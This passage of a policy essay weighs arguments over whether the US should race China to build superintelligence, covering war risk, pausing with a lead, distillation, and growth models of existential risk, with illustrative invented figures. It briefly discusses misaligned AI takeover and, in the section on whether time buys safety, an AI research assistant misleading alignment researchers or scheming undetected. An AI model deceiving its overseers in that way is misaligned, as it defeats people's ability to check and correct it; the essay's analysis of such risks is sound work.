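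Katzke and Futerman suggest that the rival might begin with a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. It is hard to say how likely that is. States have sabotaged weaker countries' nuclear programmes, as with Stuxnet in Iran, but attacking a nuclear superpower would be far riskier.

Rendall and colleagues add that governments could easily misjudge the balance of power. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers. Others, including the political scientist James Fearon, think countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues point out that the fear of AI finding these weapons could be enough to make states quick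 to shoot in a crisis. They also acknowledge that AI could reduce the risk of war by helping countries monitor arms control agreements and by bringing growth that removes some causes of conflict.

In the earlier calculation, a ruinous war counts as part of q. If racing brings a 10 per cent chance of such a war and, if there is no war, a 20 per cent chance of losing control, the combined risk is 28 per cent. That is within the limit when a rival's win is worth 0.5, but double the limit when it is worth 0.9.

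Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by misaligned AI, misuse of obedient AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a chain of disruptions that ends in collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They stress that these rest on different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the rest. Small increases in each risk therefore add up. If five independent risks are 2 per cent each, the chance that at least one happens is just under 10 per cent. If racing raises each to 8 per cent, that chance rises to 34 per cent, which is above the limit even when a rival's win is worth only half as much as one's own.

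Even a controlled victory might be worth less than 1 to the winner's own citizens. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system powerful enough to dominate other states would also give the people who control it extraordinary power at home. A race would increase this danger, because the government would have to work quickly and in secret. If that possibility lowers the value of winning from 1 to 0.7 while the value of a rival's win stays at 0.5, the acceptable risk falls from 31 to 21 per cent.

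An advocate can answer that these dangers would remain if America held back, because China might still build superintelligence and lose control of it or provoke a war. The case for racing therefore depends on how much more dangerous a race is than the alternative, and showing that a race is very dangerous isn't enough to refute it. Katzke and Futerman reply that the alternative could be mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, racing alone was worth 4 and mutual restraint 3, but they think racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, which turns the contest into what they call a trust dilemma.

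Suppose racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and the other payoffs stay the same. A state should then hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, for a payoff of 3 instead of 2, and race if it expects its rival to race, for a payoff of 2 instead of 0. If it is unsure, it should hold back when it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will. So racing is no longer always the better choice, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that it may be warranted against a rival who is certain to race.

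### Spending a lead on safety

Someone can accept nearly all of this and still argue for racing. The most persuasive argument is that if somebody is going to build dangerous AI, it is better for a careful developer to be ahead, because a developer with a lead can stop and make its system safe without being overtaken.

Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, explains how this might work. He prefers what he calls Plan A, a global pause that would ideally last for decades. Plan C, the one Buterin criticised, is for a world in which nobody can get a global pause. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause together for as long as their joint lead over the first careless competitor. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research and release a superintelligence just before that competitor caught up. Alexander wants them to wait to pause until they can do this research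 with AI that is almost superintelligent. He admits the plan is dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one for that situation.

Alexander criticizes "SURA" ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the position that careful companies should stop regardless of what their competitors do, and that their employees should quit. He thinks this would throw away the best chance of survival in a world where the race continues.

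Anthropic has expressed the same worry. In June 2026 it called for a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, but it warned that a company slowing down alone could make everyone less safe if less cautious developers carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026).

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) gives an economic version of the argument. Precautions such as closer monitoring during training, or delay when something looks risky, take money and time, so a company can take them only if it has a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. Decker also sees no realistic path to AI killing everyone for at least three years. If he is right, a pause today would use up the lead before it was needed. Barnett's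 company Mechanize sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent.

This argument changes the calculation, which assumed that loss of control was equally likely whoever won. Let a be the careful developer's own risk and b the rival's. The value of racing is then

w_r(1 − a) + (1 − w_r)(1 − b)v.

Suppose the rival has a 60 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, while the careful developer's risk if it holds back and still wins is 10 per cent, as before. With the chances of winning unchanged, racing is better as long as the careful developer's risk when it races is below 50 per cent if v is 0.5, or below 41 per cent if v is 0.9. The limits in the earlier calculation were 31 and 14 per cent, so the case for racing is much stronger when the rival is reckless than when it is merely foreign.

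Now suppose the careful developer also starts with a 60 per cent risk when it races, and each month of its pause removes a tenth of the risk that remains:

| Length of pause | Remaining risk | Better choice if v = 0.5 | Better choice if v = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 54% | Hold back | Hold back |
| 2 months | 49% | Race | Hold back |
| 6 months | 32% | Race | Race |

These figures are also invented, but they show that the argument holds only if the lead is long enough, the leader uses it for safety, and the extra time makes the system safer. If research removes only 2 per cent of the remaining risk each month, the pause has to last about nine months when v is 0.5 and nineteen when v is 0.9. If being raced against made the rival more reckless and raised its risk to 80 per cent, a two-month pause would no longer be enough in either case.

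### Whether the lead would be long enough

Alexander gives the examples of a company with a six-month lead and two companies with a joint lead of two months. According to CA23, Anthropic will probably have less than a month of lead time to use. Lifland, an AI forecaster at the AI Futures Project, believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China.

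These estimates refer to different leads. Anthropic might be a few weeks ahead of another American company while the United States is months ahead of China. Which lead matters depends on who counts as careful. If every leading American company is careful and agrees to pause, the pause can last until China catches up. If one of them is careless, the pause can last only until that company catches up, even if China is still months behind.

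Going faster may not lengthen the lead much. If followers can copy the leader, its progress speeds them up too, so the dangerous moment arrives sooner and the gap hardly changes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, lists the claim that racing burns valuable time among the key arguments for stopping. A leader can also widen the gap by slowing its rivals, for instance by protecting its secrets better, without bringing the dangerous moment forward.

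Lifland would use the lead differently. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China it is serious, then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. So even someone who accepts that the United States must not lose to China can reject going as fast as possible.

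### Whether the leader would spend it

A company that has raced for years would have to stop just when its product was most valuable. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on tools for slowing automated AI development. The statement says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure would probably be greatest near the end of the race, when investors could see the payoff and each week of delay brought competitors closer.

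Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, thinks companies seldom act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors, as a promise to pause if others do would require. Plan C faces the same difficulty, since the leader would have to judge whether its AI was close to the danger point and guess how far behind everyone else was. Stopping too early would waste much of its lead, and by the time it stopped it might already have lost control.

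Irving also thinks Alexander argues against the weakest kind of unilateral pause. A company could stop improving its models' capabilities, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody followed. This would use up only some of its lead, and the company would learn whether its competitors were willing to stop. It would also show outsiders that the company could pause, which they otherwise have to take on trust.

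Trust is also the main issue for Buterin. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, he cites an earlier essay in which Alexander called logical debate an asymmetric weapon, because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one, because it works equally well for good and bad people. Buterin thinks Plan C goes against everything Alexander used to argue on this subject. Any developer can decide that it is the careful one and speed up for that reason, and if several do, they end up racing each other.

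*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says that he too favours win-win bargains. He disagrees about what to do when bargaining fails. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or its soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but he doesn't think any country should do so while its enemies keep theirs.

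Pace offers different comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens plans to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. In another, a company that works on AI safety switches to building a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than those of the company already building one. Pace asks whether an employee should stay, or quit and condemn both companies.

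Neither set of comparisons settles the question. A Ukrainian soldier doesn't endanger the whole world by fighting, but a careful AI developer may do so by building AI, so Alexander's examples leave out the risk that worries his critics most. In Pace's Mexican example, the government has already defeated one group and can arrest the other. Nobody has such authority over every AI developer in the world, but the American government has it over American companies. The comparison therefore supports advice to Washington better than advice to a company that can't stop its competitors.

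Mowshowitz takes a position between the two. He agrees that a global pause would be best, that it probably won't happen, and that much of humanity's chance of surviving comes from scenarios that rely on something like Plan C. But he doubts that it hurts Plan C to call for companies to stop. He expects reasonable calls of this kind to help the plan on balance, though he is unsure.

### Whether time would buy safety

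Alexander gives a good reason for pausing late, and Bostrom's timing model also favoured a pause once researchers had the real system to study. But a system that helps with the research might also mislead the researchers who rely on it. That danger is greatest if alignment is hard, which is when they would most need the help. CA23 defends Anthropic's strategy partly by arguing that it might be optimal if the risk of misalignment is negligible, but in that case the leader hardly needs a pause.

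Decker raises a more basic problem, although he uses it against people who want to pause. He thinks we will never know that we have solved alignment, because we can't prove that an AI isn't scheming, or that any AI we ask to check it isn't scheming too. A pause until alignment is solved would therefore never end. He compares this to language, where nobody can prove that two people mean the same thing by a word, yet people manage to communicate.

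Decker's comparison is less reassuring than he intends, because people who misunderstand each other usually find out and try again. His point also counts against the plan to use a lead for safety work. A leader that can't tell when its system is safe enough won't know whether its pause has worked. Decker could answer that the leader needs only good evidence, not proof. That is a reasonable standard, but under it a longer pause could also end once the evidence was good enough.

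Under Plan C, the competitor's progress sets the release date. On the figures above, a controlled win for the rival is worth 0.5 (v), and a reckless rival has a 40 per cent chance of keeping control, so its win is worth 0.2. A leader who reached the deadline without having learned anything would still have a 40 per cent chance of controlling its own system, which is worth 0.4. If the leader could neither stop the rival nor wait any longer, it would do better to release its own system, even with a 60 per cent chance of that system escaping.

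## Whether rivals would go as fast anyway

Plan C treats a careless competitor's progress as a fixed deadline. The race version of the argument does much the same, because holding back means losing only if the rival keeps going. Its premise is that a rival's speed and care do not depend on one's own. In the notation Pearl used for the sure-thing principle:

P(rival's speed and care | do(accelerate)) = P(rival's speed and care | do(hold back))

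This can be true of a slow rival as well as a fast one, provided that one's own choice makes no difference.

The premise that rivals would go as fast anyway can fail in three ways. A rival might respond to acceleration by racing harder. The leader's advances might leak or be copied, so that going faster speeds up both sides. Or the rival might be willing to slow down if others did. In each case, holding back loses less ground than advocates of racing expect. But a rival could also react in ways that favour racing, by giving up when the leader pulls away or by speeding up when the leader pauses. So a critic of racing has to show how China reacts to what America does, not just that it reacts.

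### How far behind China is

The size of the American lead determines how much the United States could slow down without falling behind if China did not change its pace in response. Sacks's June 2026 figure of six to nine months is one of many estimates of that lead.

Some estimates compare test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found Chinese models 6 per cent behind US models in June, compared with 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. Qi cites a gap of only 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. These percentages are hard to interpret because a small difference in score near the top of a test can reflect a large difference in ability, and neither figure shows how long the gap would take to close.

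Other estimates are in months. The research group Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, but this is not quite a comparison of China with America. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably the better guide to real ability.

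Expert estimates of the American lead in AI can change within a week. In July, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to twelve months. Then the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, and Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded a platform for comparing models, said the gap might be only two or three months. Guancha's *中国AI只差两三个月* (2026), a Chinese summary of American coverage, reports both estimates.

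All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. More importantly, they measure the gap while America is going at full speed. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the most important question is how big the gap would be if America slowed down.

### Copying and distillation

To work out whether China would go as fast anyway, tilmanr and Schaeffer divide its AI capability into two parts. One part comes from China's own chips, talent and data. The other comes from the United States, through smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training environments, help from American models, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. They think distillation especially deserves attention because it may matter a great deal and the United States could act against it.

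Qi reports that in September 2026 Amodei urged the United States to crack down on alleged distillation by Chinese laboratories. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. People disagree about how much China depends on American work. Alexander wrote in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay from late 2025, that most advances by one country quickly spread to the other or are stolen by it. The writer Rohit Krishnan replied in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* that industrial espionage and stolen models definitely did not seem to be driving Chinese innovation. His claim does not rule out a role for distillation, which requires neither espionage nor stolen models.

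Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much Chinese progress depends on American work, but it is possible to see what difference the figure would make. Suppose America has an eight-month lead and both countries are progressing at the same rate. America then goes at half speed for a year, so it makes only six months' worth of progress. The part of China's progress that derives from America also halves:

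| Share of Chinese progress that derives from America | Chinese progress during the year | American lead at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 2 months |
| 30% | 10.2 months | 3.8 months |
| 60% | 8.4 months | 5.6 months |
| All | 6 months | 8 months |

At first, the lead would probably shrink faster than this, because Chinese companies could keep learning from models that American companies had already released. This method, called distillation, would be much less useful for overtaking American companies, because once Chinese companies caught up, they would have nothing left to copy.

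An advocate of racing can reply that America should stop the copying and keep going. If that worked, it would bring the premise closer to the truth, because American advances would no longer speed China up. Distillation would be hard to block completely, since a company that sells access to its models has to show customers the models' outputs, but blocking even some of it would help.

### What China is aiming for

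Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow" in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. On his account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, it accepts having models one or two years behind America's and tries to win by using AI more widely, in factories, robots, drones and weapons. He infers that Chinese leaders don't really believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they would not be so calm about that gap.

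Official targets fit this account fairly well. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 concentrates on adoption, and aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. A 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is ambitious but is not a programme for building superintelligence first.

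China's spending also suggests that it is moving more slowly than America. Alexander wrote that America's data centre boom had no Chinese equivalent. In November 2026, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that China is "probably many years behind" in chips. A government that expected a decisive contest within two or three years would presumably buy every chip it could. But Chinese companies can smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad, so low orders don't prove that demand is low.

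Krishnan is less confident about China's intentions, and calls its disbelief in superintelligence "an unstable parameter". He points out that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in it, and that the Communist Party has an extraordinary record of redirecting money towards whatever it comes to see as strategic.

If Krishnan is right that China is not yet racing for superintelligence, a conspicuous American race could persuade it to start. Alexander discusses a related argument for selling chips to China, which is that a very large American lead might frighten Beijing into making chip independence its first priority instead of roughly its fifth. He thinks this is too clever, and adds that anyone who wants a small lead for that reason can't consistently object to safety rules because they might shrink the lead. His point about consistency is fair, but he doesn't show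 that a large lead wouldn't frighten Beijing in this way.

### Reactions to a slowdown, and the Trump-Xi meetings

After Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Chinese experts interviewed by Qi for the *Global Times* thought that the companies asking for a slowdown and the officials refusing one both wanted to contain China. They had some reason to think so, because Amodei had also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and the crackdown on distillation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, answered the calls for a slowdown by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". But another of Qi's experts, Zhou Mi, said that no country could handle AI's challenges alone and that the major economies needed to coordinate.

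Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington later that month. The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

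Neither Trump nor Xi agreed to slow AI development at their summit. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, quotes Trump as saying that he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is", while Xi called for AI to stay under human control.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent had said beforehand that the two countries expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue included no commitment to slow development. Xi again asked for coordination on AI's security risks, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump told other leaders there that he opposed global regulation that could constrain AI (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi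 Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that both presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human decision. The US government tightened its restrictions on China's access to chips the same week.

Thompson often hears that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't, but this record doesn't fully support that claim. The American government has not offered mutual restraint, so China has not refused it. Xi's statements don't show that he would accept such an offer either, because the country that is behind has an obvious interest in asking for caution and would gain if only the country ahead slowed down. The meetings do show that the two governments can reach small agreements about AI while competing over it.

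### How much ground restraint would lose

If the premise is true and China would not react at all, a country that held back would lose ground. Whether that mattered would depend on how much ground it lost and whether there was a point at which one side would win the race.

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander gives nuclear weapons as an example of a technology with a finish line, since a country either has them or doesn't. He thinks AI would work like that only if a system began improving itself so fast that a lead of a few months became insurmountable. But everyone he knows who expects this also expects disaster, because nobody would have time to correct the system between one stage and the next. He accuses advocates of racing of treating AI as an ordinary technology when they discuss alignment but as a decisive one when they discuss China.

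The two-scenario argument can answer the charge of inconsistency, because it treats AI as an ordinary technology and AI as a decisive one in separate scenarios. Alexander also gives little attention to a middle possibility, in which AI improves quickly enough to upset the military balance within a year or two but slowly enough for engineers to correct the AI. The case for racing is probably strongest in that case.

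In his later essay, Alexander accepts for the sake of argument that America must stay ahead, and estimates what safety rules would cost. He estimated in late 2025 that America had ten times China's computing power, which he thought gave it a lead of one to two years. The bills most discussed then, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, required the largest developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help someone attack infrastructure or build a biological weapon. Alexander guessed that the testing would cost about $25 million, a thousandth of the cost of training a $25 billion model. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staffing and delay would bring the total closer to 1 per cent. If future rules added another 1 per cent, America's tenfold advantage would fall to 9.8-fold.

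If a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years, and each doubling adds the same amount of time, then that 2 per cent loss shortens the lead by three to six days. Alexander compares this with selling advanced chips to China, which could reduce the advantage to about twofold. On the same scale, that would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. He observes that Sacks, a strong opponent of safety rules, worked to dismantle the export controls.

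Alexander also thinks safety rules might help America compete. Security measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also keep spies out, and tracking chips would make smuggling them harder. American caution might also strengthen people in China who want their own government to be careful. If it did, China would show some restraint too.

Krishnan agrees with most of these points but not with the conclusion. He objects that compliance slows a whole organisation more than its direct cost suggests. Facebook's legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 per cent, but he thinks the strain it puts on the business is far greater. Alexander's 1 per cent already includes an allowance for delay, which answers part of this objection. Krishnan would have to show that the people who gave Alexander that figure were too optimistic. That is possible, because a delay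 that costs little money may still matter a lot in a close race.

Krishnan adds that rules tend to accumulate, and that their effect on the race depends on which future America is in. He lists five uncertain factors, including how fast AI takes off and how hard alignment is. With four levels for each, there are 1,024 possible futures, and he thinks Alexander's argument works in only some of them. He also contrasts a world of "mundane AI", where losing would leave America in Europe's position, with one where "AI is god" and losing would be permanent. These are close to the two columns of the two-scenario table, but Krishnan doesn't conclude that America should race in both. He wants people to say which rule they mean and which future it is for.

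The evidence from 2026 weakens Alexander's case somewhat. If America's lead is nearer four months than one or two years, a six-day delay is still minor, but a one-month delay uses up a quarter of it. Alexander was also estimating the delay from light regulation. He accepts that competition with China would be a relevant objection to rules strong enough to slow American AI substantially. His figures show that America can test its models without losing much of its lead, which doesn't settle whether it could halve its speed.

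### The case that China would not slow down

The best defence of the premise is that China has its own reasons to develop AI quickly, even if it isn't reckless. Chinese companies compete with each other as well as with American ones, and they would want better models even if OpenAI and Anthropic disappeared. The government also has economic and military reasons to want them. If a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back, they may already be going as fast as they can, so an American slowdown would neither speed them up nor give them a reason to stop.

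Even if both governments wanted to slow down, each would be tempted to cheat, because in a prisoner's dilemma the best result for either side is to continue while the other stops. According to Qi, Amodei said the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was that China and other adversaries might not slow down too.

Cheating might also be hard to detect. Inspectors can count chips and measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but they can't as easily tell whether the chips are answering customers' questions or training a new model. Researchers can also improve their training methods without buying any hardware. When the lead is only a few months, a secret project might erase that lead before anyone was sure the project existed. Both governments know this, so each has a reason to suspect the other of cheating.

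These are good reasons to doubt that China would slow down because America asked it to, or that an unverified promise would last. They give much weaker support to the premise as a whole, because they don't address copying. A Chinese laboratory that distrusts the American government and wants to go as fast as possible will still go faster when it has better American models to learn from. Even an imperfect agreement could also make a rival that cheats slower than it would be in an open race, because a secret project can't openly buy chips or recruit hundreds of researchers.

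### If the rival responds fully, partly or not at all

The previous section's calculation can show how much China could slow in response to an American slowdown before the race version fails. As before, a controlled win is worth 1, a rival's controlled win is worth 0.5 and loss of control is worth 0. Suppose that if both countries race, America has a 60 per cent chance of winning and the risk of losing control is 30 per cent. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 0.56. Suppose also that if America holds back and China doesn't, America's chance of winning drops to 30 per cent and the risk falls only to 25 per cent. If China slows just as much, America keeps its 60 per cent chance and the risk falls to 10 per cent. These figures are invented, and the middle rows of the table assume that the effects are proportional to how much China slows.

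| How much of America's restraint China matches | America's chance of winning | Risk of losing control | Value of holding back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 25% | 0.49 | Race |
| A third | 40% | 20% | 0.56 | Neither |
| Half | 45% | 17.5% | 0.60 | Hold back |
| All | 60% | 10% | 0.72 | Hold back |

It doesn't matter here why China slows down. It might choose to, or it might simply have less to copy.

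On these figures, the race version succeeds unless the rival matches more than a third of America's restraint. That threshold depends on how bad a Chinese victory would be. If a Chinese victory would be worth nothing, China would have to match about 65 per cent of America's restraint before holding back became the better choice. If it would be worth 0.9, America should hold back even if China didn't respond at all.

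If a Chinese victory is worth 0.5 and China will match either all of America's restraint or none of it, holding back is better when the chance of a full match is above about 31 per cent. An advocate of racing could reasonably put the chance lower, but her argument would then depend on an estimate of Chinese behaviour. Someone who put the chance above that threshold could accept the rest of her reasoning and still favour holding back.

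The defence version also relies on this premise when it assumes attackers will have powerful AI whatever America does. Bessent used a form of that argument in November, when he said keeping America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. If Chinese companies build those models partly by distilling American ones, faster American progress gives defenders better tools but also improves the models they must defend against.

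## Whether moving faster shortens the danger

Supporters of the exposure version would want AI development to move fast even if every country agreed on a common pace, because the dangerous period would end sooner. This is the best-developed formal argument for speed in the real-risk scenario, but it relies on a claim about how danger builds up that is true of only some dangers.

### Risks from time and risks from steps

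Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a situation, and it grows the longer the situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid strike, which is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029 if nobody can deflect asteroids. A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and its size doesn't generally depend on how long the move takes. A soldier crossing a field under shellfire is safer if he runs, but running doesn't help if the danger is mines.

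The EA Forum entry calls AI perhaps the clearest step risk. It also suggests that most existential risk is step risk, because most of it comes from human activity rather than nature. That inference is weak because human activity also creates state risks, such as the danger from nuclear arsenals, which lasts as long as the arsenals exist. AI probably carries both kinds of risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* counts the danger from a model in use as a state risk, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions each month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step risk.

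Whether the state risks or the step risk is larger matters a great deal for policy. According to *Superintelligence 27*, notes from a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, Bostrom thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI itself. That was a big reason he considered fast progress in computer hardware broadly undesirable. His later timing model favours more haste partly because it includes ordinary mortality, which is also a danger that grows with time.

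### Why growth might make the world safer

The most careful argument that speed reduces danger is in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote *Situational Awareness*. They start from the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over the whole future gives a total hazard X, and the chance that catastrophe never happens is e^(−X).

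Suppose the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. Faster progress then means less time at each level, so each level adds less to the total risk. People living through an acceleration might see the hazard rate rise and conclude that accelerating was a mistake, but it would have improved their descendants' chance of surviving. Stopping for good is the worst choice in this model, because any constant hazard rate, however small, eventually leads to catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to its condition in 1924. The yearly danger was perhaps much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and with enough replays, one would presumably end in catastrophe.

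Speed helps here only if technology eventually brings the hazard rate down towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that this simple model gives no reason to expect such a fall, so they add one, which is that richer societies are willing to sacrifice more for safety. In their second model, the hazard rate is

δ = constant × A^α × x^β.

A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume, and x is the share of that amount they consume. They give up the rest to reduce risk, for example by banning a dangerous process or paying for pandemic detection. Technology raises the hazard (α is above zero), but β is larger than α, so a society that kept consumption constant and spent all its gains on safety would become safer.

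Poor societies value extra consumption highly and adopt risky technologies as they arrive. As people get richer, more consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so they spend a growing share on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises at first and later falls. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve and have also proposed it for pollution. The hazard rate falls fast enough to prevent an eventual catastrophe only if each doubling of income is worth less than the one before.

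There is some evidence that people behave this way. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites sharp rises in the share of spending that goes to health and in research on alternative energy.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the model with growth of 2 per cent a year and a current hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard rises for about another 25 years before it falls, and humanity's long-run chance of survival is about 65 per cent. Even though the model favours speed, a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, and a small mistake made in haste could cancel the gain.

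They limit the result to an acceleration of everything that affects the hazard rate, including vaccines and other protective technologies. In their counterexample, danger grows with technology while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable, and speeding up the technology alone can turn a decent chance of survival into no chance at all. The wealth effect also depends on governments choosing safety policy well. The result is not an argument against regulation, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes the world in their model safer. They add that if Andreessen's 2023 essay means that society should never give up much consumption for safety, their paper does not support it.

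### How much danger growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks instead how long society should use a technology that makes people richer but might kill everyone. In his simple model, each year of AI use raises consumption by 10 per cent and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction. People should continue until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the risk. That value is now about 6 for an average American.

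The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

| Value of extra consumption | Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is worth the same | 1% | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| Each doubling is worth half as much as the last | 1% | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| Either | 2% | 0 | None | None |

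At a yearly risk of 2 per cent, growth divided by risk is 5, which is less than 6, so people should stop at once. But Jones finds that if AI also reduced mortality, people could reasonably accept much larger risks, because longer lives compensate for the danger of dying in a way that more consumption doesn't.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result seems to conflict with Jones's, but both depend on richer people valuing safety more. They differ in where the danger comes from. In Jones's model, a given amount of AI use carries the same risk however quickly it happens, so going faster only brings the risk forward, and the only way to avoid it is to stop earlier. If advanced AI is like that, the exposure version of the argument gives no reason to go faster. Going slower wouldn't be safer either, because the same steps would be just as dangerous later.

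### When doubling the speed helps

In *AI acceleration*, published in his newsletter Faster, please!, James Pethokoukis uses the growth result as a policy argument. He compares development to climbing a ladder with dangerous rungs, where a slow climber spends longer on each one. If making AI safe takes ten steps, he argues, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure. He tells policymakers that "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all". He also mentions Jones's more cautious findings and lists targeted measures, such as better security at AI laboratories.

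His advice goes further than the paper, which is about technology as a whole. AI is one part of technology, and it might advance faster without matching progress in the technologies and policies that contain it. The ladder analogy also leaves out the chance that climbing faster makes a fall more likely.

A simple model can include it. Suppose humanity has to take N steps before it is safe, at a speed of s steps a year, and the yearly hazard is a × s^b. The crossing takes N/s years, so the total hazard is

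(a × s^b) × (N/s) = aN × s^(b−1).

The exponent b measures how strongly haste adds to the danger. Let aN be 0.2, an invented figure, so that the chance of surviving at the original speed (s = 1) is about 82 per cent. Doubling the speed has these effects:

| b | Yearly hazard | Length of the crossing | Total hazard | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Unchanged | Halved | 0.1 | 90% |
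| 1 | Doubled | Halved | 0.2 | 82% |
| 2 | Quadrupled | Halved | 0.4 | 67% |

Speed reduces the total danger if b is below 1 and increases it if b is above 1. Pethokoukis's ladder corresponds to b = 0, and Jones's model to b = 1.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner analyse the same exponent, which they call ζ. They find that good policy can make speed safer even when b is somewhat above 1, because faster progress prompts people to take more precautions, and one precaution may cover several experiments. For example, monitoring sewage for new viruses protects against every laboratory in the area, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. They say their formula overstates the advantage of shared precautions.

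Real dangers are mixed. Suppose the total hazard of 0.2 combines a state risk, which shrinks as the crossing gets shorter, with a step risk for which b is 2. The best speed then depends on which is larger:

| Speed | Survival if state risk is 0.05 and step risk 0.15 | Survival if state risk is 0.15 and step risk 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 60% | 22% |
| Half | 84% | 72% |
| Unchanged | 82% | 82% |
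| Double | 72% | 84% |
| Ten times | 22% | 60% |

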